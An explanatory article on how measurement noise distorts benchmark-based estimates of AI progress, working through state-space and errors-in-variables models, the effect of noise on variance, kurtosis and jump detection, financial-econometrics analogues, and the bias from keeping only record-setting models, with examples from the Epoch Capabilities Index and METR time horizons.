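# Separating Evaluation Noise from Real Change in AI Capability: State-Space and Errors-in-Variables Models

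## What a series of benchmark scores contains

AI benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks on which developers and outside evaluators score AI models. Analysts arrange the scores by release date to estimate the pace of AI development, and they treat unusually large steps as possible breakthroughs. Some of the movement in any such series is measurement noise, because a second evaluation of the same model would usually give a somewhat different score. Statistical methods for separating this noise from real change include Kalman filters, hierarchical Bayesian models, errors-in-variables regression and deconvolution. The separation matters most for claims about sudden jumps, because noise can look like a jump or hide a real one.

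Two releases from spring 2025 illustrate the difficulty. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 31 March 2025, scored 144.63 points, and OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 147.06. That is a gain of 2.43 points in 16 days, or about 55 points a year. Epoch estimates that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The steps before and after this one look just as odd. The paces below are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

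| Step between record-setting models | Days | Gain in ECI points | Pace, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to o1 | 96 | 6.03 | 23 |
| o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 1.96 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 | 16 | 2.43 | 55 |
| o3 to o3-pro | 55 | 0.45 | 3 |

If the scores are exact, progress ran at four times its normal speed for two weeks and then almost stopped. It is also possible that nothing unusual happened, and that one score came out a little low and the next a little high. Epoch's 90% intervals, 142.62 to 147.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 145.34 to 148.51 for o3, are wide enough to allow this. Distinguishing a burst of progress from noise requires knowing, besides the two scores, how noisy each score is and how irregular real progress usually is.

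### The index and the time horizon

Like an IQ score, the ECI is meant to capture a broad ability that shows in many different tasks. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmarks because other models' results link those benchmarks together. Good results on hard benchmarks count for more, and Epoch infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results. Epoch fixes the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, Epoch AI explains, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the full estimation, which does not use release dates and so does not pull the scores towards a smooth trend. However, Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can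 shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures something narrower and easier to picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the time that skilled humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To obtain it, METR has professionals work through a suite of mostly software tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length (where no usable times exist, METR relies on an estimate). Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for this curve that is equivalent to

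P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 worked on them. Its chance of success also varied among tasks of about that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third and had mixed results on the rest. By May 2026 the suite had too few long tasks for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,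 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update of 20 November 2026, which extended the measurements. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Two equations

Both measures aim at a quantity that nobody observes directly. This quantity is *latent capability*, written μ: the level of ability that lies behind a score. The *observed score*, y, is the published number. *Measurement noise*, ε, is the part of the score that would come out differently if someone evaluated the same model again under equally valid conditions, for example with other tasks of the same kind or simply in another run. For a model released at time t,

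y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)

or in words: observed score = latent capability + measurement noise.

This noise was unusually easy to see in January 2026, when METR moved its evaluations to new software and enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR (2026) first ran the old tasks on both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old software to 164 on the new, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. When both the software and the tasks changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5 itself had not improved, but its revision equals about three and a half months of progress at the 165-day doubling time that METR had estimated on the old suite for models since 2023 (a calculation from METR's figures). Not all of this is noise in the strict sense, because METR believes that the new tasks have a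 slightly different spread of difficulty, which would change the quantity being estimated.

A further equation describes how capability moves from one release to the next:

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + drift + η(t)

New capability equals previous capability plus steady progress, called drift, and an irregular part, η. Drift is the gain that the trend predicts for the time elapsed, which at 14 points a year is about 0.6 ECI points in 16 days. η is positive when a release advances further than the trend predicts and negative when it falls short. Drift and η together make up the *true change*. A *jump* is a true change far larger than the trend predicts for the time elapsed, so it appears as a very large positive η. Statisticians call this pair of equations a *state-space model*. In its simplest form, it assumes that ε and η average zero and are independent of each other.

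What makes separation possible is that the two disturbances leave different traces. A positive η raises the level from which all later progress starts, so its effect lasts. A positive ε raises a single score and has no influence on the next model. Subtracting one observed score from the next gives

y(t) − y(t−1) = drift + η(t) + ε(t) − ε(t−1)

The noise in each score is thus added to the change before it and subtracted from the change after it, so a score that is too high exaggerates the first gain and shrinks the second. This could produce the slowdown in the table from 55 points a year to 3, but so could a real advance followed by a period of slow progress.

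For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the drift accounts for about 0.61 of the 2.43 points. The other 1.82 points combine η and the two measurement errors. If both scores were exact, o3 brought about seven weeks of extra progress. If Gemini's score was 0.9 points too low and o3's was 0.9 points too high, η was practically zero. How to divide the 1.82 points depends on the variance of the measurement noise, *r*, and the variance of η, *q*, called the process variance. The larger *r* is relative to *q*, the more of a surprising score an analyst should attribute to noise.

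Adding noise to capability in this way only makes sense on a suitable scale. Raw percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, where large differences in ability produce small differences in score. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts take their logarithm, which makes a rise from one hour to two count the same as a rise from four to eight. Even this scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so an apparent jump can come partly from the scale.

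### Spread and tails

Suppose the irregular parts of eight successive changes were +2, −2, +2, −2, +2, −2, +2 and −2 ECI points. Their average is zero. Their *variance*, the average squared distance from that average, is 4. Their *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, is 2 points and gives a typical size for the deviations in the original units.

If six of the eight changes were instead zero, one were +4 and one were −4, the variance would still be 4 and the standard deviation 2, but progress would consist of long calm stretches with a rare large move. *Excess kurtosis* differs between the two cases. It is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. The alternating changes give 16/16 − 3 = −2, and the mostly zero ones give 64/16 − 3 = 1. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has an excess kurtosis of zero, and positive values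 usually indicate heavier tails. Because fourth powers give extreme values so much weight, one or two observations can decide the result in a short series.

The *tail probability*, the chance that a change exceeds some stated large size, is more concrete. If η has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, it exceeds +6 points about once in 740 releases. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed alternative, has an excess kurtosis of 6. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it exceeds +6 points about once in 170 releases. The probabilities of exceeding +4 points are nearly the same, at 2.3% for the normal and 2.5% for the Student-t. It is therefore hard to estimate how often extreme changes occur from changes of ordinary size. Measurement noise makes this harder still because it alters both the variance and the kurtosis of the observed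 changes.

### Level, trend and jumps

How much noise matters depends on what an analyst wants to learn from the series. To estimate a particular model's capability, the analyst needs μ at a single date, and any error in that date's score carries over in full to the estimate. In late 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher who helped develop the measure admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

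The speed of the trend is easier to establish, because it is estimated from many models and some errors don't affect it. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as they should, every time horizon would double, but on a logarithmic scale the line would move up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers did shift the horizons themselves, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

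Errors that differ between old and new models can still bias the slope. METR's January 2026 revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger human testers to harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but could not test with the available data.

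Estimating how large true jumps can be is harder still, because the answer depends on the distribution of η, especially its rare extreme values, which averaging over many models obscures. Subtracting the scores of two neighbouring models cancels any error that affects both equally, but their separate errors remain and can easily be as large as the change itself. An accurate slope does not help, since very different distributions of η are compatible with the same slope.

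Data are also scarce. Epoch AI fits its current trend to 13 record-setting models, which give only 12 changes. If each release had a 1 in 170 chance of an extreme jump, as in the heavy-tailed example above, 12 changes would include one only about 7% of the time. Seeing none is therefore weak evidence that such jumps do not happen.

### Where the methods come from

Most of these problems are older than AI benchmarks. Rudolf Kalman published the Kalman filter in 1960, and engineers used it to track moving objects such as spacecraft from imprecise readings, updating the estimated position after each one. Econometricians later applied the same mathematics to economic data in *structural time series* models, which split a series into trend, seasonal and irregular components. Errors-in-variables methods come from regression theory, where statisticians found that error in an explanatory variable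 distorts the estimated slope. METR has already tried one errors-in-variables correction on the human task times it uses to estimate its horizons. The ECI uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Deconvolution grew out of density estimation, the branch of statistics that estimates a whole distribution from a sample, and is used when every observation contains noise.

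## How ignored measurement error changes variance, kurtosis and tail probabilities

Analysts who look for jumps work with the changes between scores, and every change contains two measurement errors, one from each score. Ignoring those errors makes progress look more irregular than it was, and it usually makes large steps look more common. However, normally distributed noise with constant variance pulls excess kurtosis towards zero, so when a process has real jumps, its measured changes can look closer to a normal distribution than the true changes are.

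### Variance and reversals

Let D(t) stand for the difference between neighbouring scores, y(t) − y(t−1), which as before is

D(t) = drift + η(t) + ε(t) − ε(t−1)

Suppose for now that the gaps between releases are equal, so that drift is a fixed number and adds nothing to the variance. The other three terms are independent, and the variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. The minus sign makes no difference, because variance squares every deviation. The irregular part η contributes q and each error contributes r:

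variance of D = q + 2r

An analyst who treats the scores as exact attributes all of the variance, q + 2r, to true change. If q and r both equal 1, the estimated process variance is 3 instead of 1, and the typical irregular movement looks 1.7 times as large as it is. A longer series does not correct this, because it only makes the estimate of q + 2r more precise.

The term 2r applies when the errors in neighbouring scores are independent. If their correlation is ρ, the noise contributes 2r(1 − ρ) instead. For example, flawed questions on a benchmark may raise the scores of two successive models by similar amounts, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared error. With ρ = 0.5, the variance of D is q + r.

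Noise also links each change to the next one. The following difference is

D(t+1) = drift + η(t+1) + ε(t+1) − ε(t)

The error ε(t) appears in both differences, with a plus sign in D(t) and a minus sign in D(t+1). Nothing else connects them. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from drift, is therefore −r, and dividing by the variance gives their correlation:

correlation of neighbouring differences = −r / (q + 2r)

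Without noise, the correlation between neighbouring differences is 0. It is −1/3 when q and r are equal, and it approaches −1/2 as noise grows relative to true change. It cannot go lower in this model because neighbouring differences share only one of their two errors. Differences further apart share no error and are uncorrelated.

The correlation between successive changes is negative because a lucky score exaggerates one gain and shrinks the next. On a chart, this looks like a breakthrough followed by a slump. After a real jump, the next change would be in line with the trend, so the next score helps show whether a suspected jump was real.

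The four steps from o1-mini to o3-pro have this pattern. At 14 ECI points a year, the trend predicts gains of 3.68, 3.99, 0.61 and 2.11 points. The actual gains differ from these predictions by +2.35, −2.03, +1.82 and −1.66 points (calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates). The signs alternate, as they tend to when noise is large. However, four independent deviations would alternate in sign by chance one time in eight, and this stretch of the series attracts attention partly because it looks odd.

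Four changes are also too few to estimate q and r from the formulas. The average product of neighbouring deviations is −3.83, which would make r equal to 3.83. The average squared deviation is 3.93, so q would be 3.93 − 2 × 3.83, or about −3.7, which is impossible because q is a variance. These estimates are unusable, although the direction of the result suggests a lot of noise.

### Why normal noise lowers excess kurtosis

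The effect on kurtosis follows from a similar calculation with fourth powers. Take two independent quantities, X and Y, that both average zero. When one expands (X + Y)⁴ and takes the average, every term that contains X or Y only once disappears, which leaves

average of X⁴ + 6 × var(X) × var(Y) + average of Y⁴

For a normal distribution, the average fourth power is three times the squared variance. A normal quantity with the same variance as X + Y would therefore have an average fourth power of

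3 × var(X)² + 6 × var(X) × var(Y) + 3 × var(Y)²

Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels the middle terms and leaves X's excess over the normal value plus Y's. Statisticians call this excess the *fourth cumulant*. Like variance, it adds across independent parts.

A quantity with variance v and excess kurtosis κ has a fourth cumulant of κv². Let κη be the excess kurtosis of η and κε that of the noise. Then η contributes q²κη to the difference and each error contributes r²κε, since a fourth power also removes the minus sign. Dividing by the squared variance gives

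excess kurtosis of D = (q²κη + 2r²κε) / (q + 2r)²

If the noise is normal, κε is zero. The noise then adds nothing to the numerator but enlarges the denominator, so the excess kurtosis of observed change is that of true change multiplied by (q / (q + 2r))². When q and r are equal, the observed value is one ninth of the true one. The table applies the formula to that case.

| Excess kurtosis of true change | Excess kurtosis of noise | Excess kurtosis of observed difference |
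|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 24 | 6.00 |

The Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the heavy-tailed example used earlier, has an excess kurtosis of 6. If true change has that distribution and the noise is normal, the analyst sees an excess kurtosis of 0.67 and may decide that jumps are not a concern. If true change is normal and the noise has the heavy-tailed distribution, the analyst sees 1.33 and may report jumps that never happened. When both have an excess kurtosis of 6, the observed difference has an excess kurtosis of only 2, because adding independent quantities brings a distribution closer to the normal.

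To find when noise raises excess kurtosis, set the formula greater than κη and multiply out:

q²κη + 2r²κε > κη(q² + 4qr + 4r²)

Removing q²κη from both sides and dividing by 2r² leaves

κε > 2κη(1 + q/r)

If true change has heavy tails, the tails of the noise must be much heavier to have this effect. Even when noise is so large that q/r is close to zero, its excess kurtosis must be more than twice that of true change. When q and r are equal, it must be more than four times as large, which is why an excess kurtosis of 24 in the noise only leaves the result at 6 in the last row of the table. If true change is normal, any positive excess kurtosis in the noise gives the differences positive excess kurtosis too. Whether noise hides jumps or produces false ones therefore depends on the shape of its distribution, which analysts have to learn from repeated evaluations and other outside evidence.

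### Large steps become common without heavy tails

Excess kurtosis depends only on the shape of a distribution, so a tail probability can rise steeply while excess kurtosis stays the same.

If η is normal with a variance of 1, a value above +4 is four standard deviations out and has a probability of 0.00003, or about once in 32,000 releases. If each score also has normal noise with r = 1, the observed difference, after subtracting drift, has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73. A value of +4 is then only 2.31 standard deviations out, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.0105, or about once in 96 releases. An analyst who ignored the noise would expect such jumps about 330 times as often as they occur. Checking for heavy tails would not reveal the error, because the excess kurtosis is zero with or without the noise.

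When true change is heavy-tailed, measurement noise raises the tail probability but lowers the kurtosis. If η has a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1, it exceeds +4 with probability 0.0018. Adding the same normal noise raises this probability to about 0.0114, more than six times as high, and lowers the excess kurtosis from 6 to 0.67.

Measurement noise hides most of the difference between the two cases in how often steps exceed +4. True steps above +4 are 56 times as common with the Student-t distribution as with the normal, but in the noisy differences their probabilities are 0.0114 and 0.0105, respectively. Telling the two distributions apart by counting steps above +4 would take tens of thousands of changes, but Epoch's current trend is based on 12.

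Much larger steps are more informative. If true change and noise are both normal, an observed difference above +10 would occur about once in 260 million releases. If true change follows the Student-t distribution instead, it would exceed +10 about once in 40,000 releases, even without noise. A step of 10 points would be strong evidence that true change is heavy-tailed, provided the noise is normal.

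### Heavy tails from unequal noise and unequal gaps

So far every score has had the same noise variance, but in practice some measurements are much more precise than others. Epoch's 90% interval is 4.67 points wide for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.17 points wide for o3. If both intervals reflect normal errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's noise variance is about 2.2 times o3's.

Pooling normal errors with different variances produces a distribution that is not normal. Suppose half of the errors have a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 9, so the average variance is 5. The average fourth power is 3 × 1² = 3 in the first half and 3 × 9² = 243 in the second, which gives a pooled average of 123. The excess kurtosis is therefore 123/25 − 3 = 1.92, even though every error came from a normal distribution. The pooled distribution has a tall peak created by the precise scores and tails created by the imprecise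 ones.

In general, the excess kurtosis of such a mixture is three times the variance of the noise variances, divided by the square of their average. For equal shares of errors like those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, it is only about 0.4. Moderate differences in precision therefore have little effect on kurtosis, but threefold differences in standard deviation raise it substantially.

The excess kurtosis of the differences also depends on the order of the scores. Suppose the errors again have variances of 1 and 9, and true change is normal with q = 1. If precise and imprecise scores are randomly ordered, the excess kurtosis is 0.79. If they come in long runs, nearly every difference combines two precise scores or two imprecise ones, and the excess kurtosis is about 1.59. Such runs are plausible in AI data because when a test suite has too few hard tasks for the best models, as METR's did by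 May 2026, the measurements of several successive models become imprecise together.

Unequal gaps between releases can have a larger effect, because analysts often divide each gain by the time elapsed to get a yearly pace. If the gap is g years, dividing by g makes the noise variance 2r/g². Let q now be the process variance per year, and suppose the variance of the irregular part of progress grows in proportion to time. This part then adds qg to the variance of the gain and q/g to the variance of the pace. Halving the gap therefore doubles the variance in pace that comes from true change, but quadruples the variance that comes from noise.

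The next table shows how noise alone would affect the paces of the four steps. It assumes a noise variance of 1 for every score, close to what Epoch's interval for o3 implies. The paces are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Step | Days | Pace minus 14 points a year | Standard deviation of pace from noise alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to o1 | 96 | +9 | 5.4 | +1.7 |
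| o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | −7 | 5.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 | 16 | +41 | 32.3 | +1.3 |
| o3 to o3-pro | 55 | −11 | 9.4 | −1.2 |

The step to o3 has by far the most striking pace, but relative to its noise it is less unusual than the step to o1. Its pace looks striking almost entirely because the change is divided by only 16 days.

Pooling these paces also creates heavy tails. If capability rose by exactly 14 points a year and all errors were normal with the same variance, paces over these four gaps, pooled in equal shares, would still have an excess kurtosis of 6.4, whatever that variance was. This is slightly more than the excess kurtosis of the Student-t distribution in the earlier examples, even though the process has no jumps.

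Dividing by the square root of the gap is better, because it gives the irregular part of true change the same variance over every gap. It does not solve the problem of noise. Figueroa-López and Lee (2017), in *Estimation of a noisy subordinated Brownian Motion via two-scales power variations*, derive the corresponding result for share prices. In the notation used here, and with drift left out, the expected squared change per unit of time is

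q + 2r/g

The second term grows without limit as the gap g approaches zero. For two models released a week apart, it is about 104r, so if r = 1, an analyst would add 104 to the yearly process variance. A safer method is to subtract the expected drift from each gain and divide by the standard deviation calculated from q, r and g. This makes changes with different gaps and precision comparable.

### Trading noise in financial prices

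Financial econometricians have studied these distortions in detail, because recorded share prices also contain noise. For instance, buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, so successive trade prices can bounce between two levels while the share's value stays the same. In *Warp Speed Price Moves*, Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024) write the observed return as the true return plus the current error minus the previous one. Apart from the separate drift term, this is the equation for D(t).

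Researchers can vary the gap between share prices without changing the underlying process, by sampling the same year of trading every 20 minutes or every 5 seconds. Figueroa-López and Lee did this with 2005 data for Intel and Pfizer. They estimated daily volatility (a standard deviation) and a tail parameter equal to the gap times one third of the excess kurtosis. With exact prices and a correct model, neither estimate should depend systematically on the gap.

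| Estimate | Intel, 20 minutes | Intel, 5 seconds | Pfizer, 20 minutes | Pfizer, 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility, noise ignored | 1.37% | 2.10% | 1.44% | 2.46% |
| Daily volatility, corrected | 1.31% | 1.48% | 1.43% | 1.51% |
| Tail parameter, noise ignored | 0.77 | 0.11 | 3.55 | 0.53 |
| Tail parameter, corrected | 0.65 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 2.38 |

When noise was ignored, Pfizer's estimated variance almost tripled as the spacing between observations shrank, while its tail parameter fell by 85%. Noise can therefore inflate variance and hide heavy tails at the same time in real data too. The corrected estimates are much more stable, although the tail parameters still drift.

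The correction uses two time scales. It first splits the prices into several interleaved series with wider gaps, where noise is smaller relative to true change, and averages the estimates from all of them. It then subtracts the remaining noise, estimated from changes at the finest spacing, which are almost all noise. *Adaptive Test for Jump* (Ma and Feng, 2026) uses the same principle and estimates the noise variance as half the average squared change between neighbouring prices.

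A simulation lets us compare an estimate with the true value. Barunik and Vacha (2012), in *Realized wavelet-based estimation of integrated variance and jumps*, simulated 10,000 trading days of 23,400 seconds each, with volatility that varied around a long-run yearly variance of 0.04. They added normal noise to the prices and sampled one price every five minutes, which gives 78 returns a day. They computed *realised variance*, the sum of the squared returns. On days without jumps, its average error was as follows, in the same yearly units.

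| Standard deviation of noise, as share of price | Average error in realised variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05% | 0.0100 |
| 0.10% | 0.0394 |
| 0.15% | 0.0886 |

At the highest noise level, the estimate was more than three times the long-run variance, which the formula q + 2r predicts closely. Noise adds 2r for each of the 78 five-minute returns in a day, or 78 × 252 × 2 × 0.0015² = 0.0885 over 252 trading days. At that level r is about as large as the true variance of a five-minute return, so the simulation closely resembles the example with q = r = 1.

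Noise also distorted the measurement of jumps. A common method estimates how much jumps contributed to realised variance by subtracting *bipower variation*, which multiplies the sizes of nearby returns so that a single jump has little influence on the total. In Barunik and Vacha's simulations with one jump a day, the estimated contribution fell by about half, from 0.0194 without noise to 0.0094 at the highest noise level. On days without jumps, noise made the estimate negative.

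Results from formal jump tests were more mixed. Christensen and colleagues simulated 10,000 days and applied the standard test based on bipower variation to five-minute returns, at a significance level that should produce false alarms on 5% of days without jumps. The actual rate was 9.2% with exact prices and 8.7% with normal noise. In summarizing the simulations, they attribute spurious jumps to noise, but these figures suggest that the excess false alarms came from something else, perhaps from having only 78 returns a day. Noise did make real jumps harder to find, lowering the detection rate from 39.8% to 34.2% in the version of the simulation with the most distinct jumps.

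They also tested their own method, which uses all the one-second prices and averages neighbouring ones before looking for jumps. At the settings they chose for real data, it detected 95.5% of the days with distinct jumps and gave false alarms on 4.8% of the days without any. Heavy-tailed noise produces what they call bouncebacks, rare large errors that push the price away and disappear at the next trade. With the shortest averaging window, such noise raised the false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 9.7%, and a longer window brought it down to 5.5%. Milder tails had little effect in Ma and Feng's simulations. When the noise had an excess kurtosis of 1.5, tests designed for noisy prices had false-alarm rates between 3.1% and 5.9%, almost the same as with normal noise.

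The effect of noise on a test also depends on the spacing of the data. Maneesoonthorn, Martin and Forbes (2018), in *Dynamic Price Jumps*, compared ten jump tests on five-minute returns and found that noise reduced detection only slightly. They attribute this to the five-minute gap, which is long enough for true price changes to become large relative to the errors. Barunik and Vacha's results show that five minutes is not enough when the noise is large.

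AI researchers can use the same equations but not most of the remedies, because they have far less data. A trading day has 23,400 one-second prices, enough to average out errors and to estimate the noise from the shortest intervals. A frontier series has about a dozen changes, usually weeks or months apart. Half their average squared deviation from drift estimates r + q/2 rather than r. The closest equivalent to using the shortest intervals is to evaluate one model twice. Its capability does not change between runs, so half the average squared difference between such pairs of scores estimates the part of r that varies from run to run.

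## Choosing which models and scores enter the series

Before separating noise from true change, an analyst has to decide which models and scores to include. The series could contain every model with a score, one developer's main releases, only the models that beat every earlier score, or the best score available on each day. This choice can change the estimated noise as much as the choice of statistical method does. The most common choice, including only record-setting models, removes much of the evidence that a score was too high.

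### Four versions of the same history

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. To check that the answer did not depend on the selection of models, Epoch prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

- Record-setters only, meaning models that scored strictly higher than all previous releases. Epoch and METR had used this version by default in earlier work.
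- Named releases, meaning the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- A daily maximum, which carries the best score forward each day until a new record replaces it.
- A daily interpolation, which draws a straight line from each record to the next, so that a faster run of releases does not look like faster progress.

The main conclusions held in all four versions. In a comparison of several growth curves, three measures showed an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, and the WeirdML index showed none. Three of the four versions contain the same record-setters and differ only in how they treat the days between them, which weakens this check. The named releases are a more independent test because models are included by name and developer, not by score.

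These results concern the trend, and the daily versions are unsuitable for studying jumps. The 13 record-setting models in Epoch's current trend span 635 days. Even if their 12 gains had been identical, the daily maximum would have risen on 12 days and stayed flat on the other 623, and its daily changes would have an excess kurtosis of about 48. Interpolation instead hides jumps, turning a 3-point jump after 60 days into 60 daily gains of 0.05. Both versions also make 13 measurements look like more than 600, although the daily values between records add no information.

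A series of named releases includes disappointing models, which can be informative. In the data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, GPT-5 scored 150.00, GPT-5.1 scored 149.63 about three months later, and GPT-5.2 scored 153.31 four weeks after that. Compared with a trend of 14 points a year, GPT-5.1 fell 4.1 points short, and GPT-5.2 then gained 2.6 points more than expected. Noise produces reversals like this, but GPT-5.1 may also have been no better than GPT-5. The record-setting series leaves out GPT-5.1, so this reversal does not appear in it.

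### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose two models are equally capable and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average of the two is correct in expectation, and the distance is 1.13 on average, so the higher score is too high by 0.56 on average. With more models, the overstatement grows:

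| Equally capable models | Average overstatement of the best score, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If the noise standard deviation is 1 ECI point, the highest-scoring of ten equally capable models appears about 40 days ahead of its true position on the trend. Only errors that differ between models matter here, because an error that raises every score equally does not change which model scores highest.

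A constant overstatement would shift the trend line without changing its slope. If the number of close competitors grew from three to ten over two years, the slope would rise by about 0.35 points a year, which is small compared with 14 points a year. The overstatement affects estimates of individual changes more. A state-space model assumes that measurement errors average zero, but an AI model is more likely to set a record when its error is positive.

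The simulation below shows the effect. True capability rises by exactly 0.2 points with each release, so there are no jumps and the process variance is zero. The errors come from the first twelve digits of π so that they are reproducible. Each error is the digit minus 4.5, multiplied by 0.4. Random digits transformed this way have a variance of 1.32.

| Release | Latent capability | Error | Observed score | Record |
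|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | −0.6 | 99.4 | yes |
| 2 | 100.2 | −1.4 | 98.8 | |
| 3 | 100.4 | −0.2 | 100.2 | yes |
| 4 | 100.6 | −1.4 | 99.2 | |
| 5 | 100.8 | +0.2 | 101.0 | yes |
| 6 | 101.0 | +1.8 | 102.8 | yes |
| 7 | 101.2 | −1.0 | 100.2 | |
| 8 | 101.4 | +0.6 | 102.0 | |
| 9 | 101.6 | +0.2 | 101.8 | |
| 10 | 101.8 | −0.6 | 101.2 | |
| 11 | 102.0 | +0.2 | 102.2 | |
| 12 | 102.2 | +1.4 | 103.6 | yes |

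All twelve errors average −0.07, but those of the five record-setters average +0.52. Release 6 looks like a jump because it beats the previous record by 1.8 points, nine times the drift. In the full series, the next score is 2.6 points lower, which casts doubt on the jump. The record-setting series omits that score, so it shows a breakthrough followed by a long plateau.

Keeping only the record-setters also removes the negative correlation between neighbouring changes that normally reveals noise. In the full series, after subtracting drift, this correlation is −0.54, close to the −1/2 expected when all irregular movement is noise. The formulas for *r* and *q* then give a noise variance of 1.07 and a process variance of −0.15, both roughly right. Among the record-setters, the correlation is +0.07, and the same formulas give a noise variance just below zero and a process variance of 0.87. An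 analyst using only the record-setters would conclude that the scores were exact and progress was irregular, when in fact progress was steady and the scores were noisy.

How much of the correlation remains depends on the drift. If capability rises quickly compared with the noise, nearly every release sets a record, so few scores are left out of the series. This is why the steps from o1-mini to o3-pro could still alternate around the trend, even though all five models set records.

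Tiny differences can also decide which models enter the series. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and acknowledges that some increases lie within the confidence intervals. By its count, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. In the September 2026 data, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.21 points below GPT-4, whose confidence interval is more than 9 points wide. A slightly higher score for GPT-4 Turbo would have ended GPT-4's lead 35 days earlier.

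### Estimating the frontier from all relevant releases

A better method is to choose models by a rule that does not depend on their scores, estimate all their latent levels together, and only then identify the best one. The rule might include every flagship model from the leading developers and exclude small versions built to be cheap. Models that were meant to reach the frontier but did not would then stay in the data.

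The estimation produces many *draws*, each a plausible set of latent levels for all the models. Within each draw, the analyst goes through the models in order of release date and records the highest level so far, which gives one frontier per draw. The average of these frontiers is the estimate, and their spread shows its uncertainty. Two nearly equal models each lead in some draws, so a difference of 0.2 points no longer determines the whole series.

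Taking draws does not by itself remove the overstatement. Epoch AI's index gives capability a wide, flat prior, so it starts with almost no assumption about a model's level. The draws therefore add scatter around an observed score that already contains an error. For ten equally capable models, the average maximum across draws would be too high by about 2.2 noise standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for the best observed score. The draws need to come from a statistical model that also estimates how much true capability varies between releases, and so pulls extreme scores towards the level expected from the other releases. If that model's assumptions are right, the average maximum across its draws is an unbiased estimate of the true maximum.

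Epoch AI used part of this approach in its December 2025 analysis of the ECI trend, resampling the data repeatedly and identifying the record-setting models again each time. This way, the estimated trend accounts for uncertainty about which models belong to the frontier, but resampling does not correct scores that were too high.

Releases outside the record series can also help assess the step from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3. If the March 2025 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro was unluckily low, later versions should tend to score higher. In the September 2026 data, the May version scored 143.04 and the June version 145.84. Their average is 144.44, almost the same as the March score of 144.63. This is some evidence against the March score being unluckily low, provided the versions were about equally capable and did not share the same error.

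### Revised scores and joined snapshots

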